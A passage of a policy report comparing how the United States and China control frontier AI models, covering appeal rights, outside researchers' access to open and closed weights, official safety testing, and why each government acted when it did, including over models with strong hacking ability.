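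The rights of appeal are weaker than they look in the table. A request to reconsider a MOFCOM decision goes back to MOFCOM. In the United States, the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A lawsuit would also end long after the model had stopped being new. Anthropic got Fable back by negotiating, and probably would have done so whether or not its customer had sued.

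The answers change if the model is one of the world's best at hacking. The NSA could designate it a covered frontier model, and the San Francisco lab would have good reason to cooperate. In Hangzhou, officials might apply the draft's ban on exporting malicious-code technology, which would stop both publication and the sale to the Singaporean bank.

### What outside researchers could examine

Researchers who use a domestic app or API see only the answers that pass the developer's filters, and the developer can replace the model midway through a study or close their accounts. While the June letter was in force, independent researchers could not use Fable, wherever they lived.

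Open weights give researchers far more, including the ability to repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. The main obstacle is cost. At one byte per parameter, the hypothetical model takes up 2.5 terabytes, so loading it would require at least 32 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A well-funded university could rent these, but most universities would have to use someone else's copy, which makes it harder to study the model's internals.

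Outsiders normally cannot examine a private installation. The bank could invite a researcher to test its copy, but the contract might forbid publishing the results.

Official testers can sometimes see more than the public, including versions of a model with the safeguards removed. But the NSA's tests are classified, and Chinese officials do not publish their test results from the filing, so independent researchers may never learn what either government finds.

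The American approach could also limit foreign testers' access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. If the June letter had applied then, Anthropic would apparently have needed a licence to give British staff access. Conner asks whether the secret framework also prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, British testers might find it easier to examine a published Chinese model than an unreleased American one.

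### Why the two countries differ

Market position helps explain whether companies publish their models' weights. The leading American developers sell access to models that customers cannot get elsewhere, so publishing the weights would give away their main product. Most Chinese developers have to win foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers, and open weights help. Market position also explains why House Republicans want more American open models only now that Chinese ones have taken so much of the market.

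It is a poor explanation for the American government's restrictions, though. A government concerned mainly with market share would hardly have taken Fable away from every foreign customer. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned at the time that limits on American releases could help Chinese rivals win foreign sales.

Chip supply also affects companies more clearly than governments. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, thinks the open ecosystem lets China innovate close to the frontier despite limited computing power, according to *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership*. Alibaba has more servers than China's start-ups and has kept more of its best models closed, as this explanation would predict.

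In January 2026 BIS eased its policy on selling some advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and five months later it imposed its strictest control yet on a model. Control over chips could have made Washington more relaxed about model weights, since a rival short of chips can serve even a stolen model to fewer people, but the timing does not fit that explanation well. Officials may have been compensating for the easier chip policy, but there is no evidence that they were.

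The two countries' controls take different forms because their legal traditions differ. China's internet regulator already supervised online content before chatbots existed, so it could add a filing requirement for them. American officials had no law that let them license models, and constitutional protection for speech made a general licence risky. They therefore used a voluntary programme backed by an old power over exports, though lawyers doubt that the power extends this far.

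The American legal tradition did not stop the Commerce Department from suddenly forcing two Anthropic models offline, faster than any Chinese authority is known to have acted against a frontier model. The main difference came afterwards, when Anthropic publicly objected, a customer sued and members of Congress questioned the head of BIS. Chinese companies very rarely contest such decisions in public.

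The models' perceived capability best explains when governments acted. Washington intervened over models it believed could do unusual damage if foreign intelligence services used them. Beijing was dealing with models generally thought to be well behind the American ones. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the House select committee on China in April 2026, put the gap at about seven months.

The release of GLM-5.3 complicates this explanation. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai), evidently GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If a fixed level of hacking ability triggered state controls, Beijing should have stopped Zhipu from publishing the weights.

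Chinese officials may not have known how well GLM-5.3 could hack, since no public Chinese testing regime measures this. They may also have cared less about its ability than about how it compared with American models. American companies already had stronger ones, so publishing GLM-5.3 gave the US government little it didn't already have. How officials treated a Chinese model that led the world in hacking would help distinguish between these explanations, but no Chinese lab is known to have built one.
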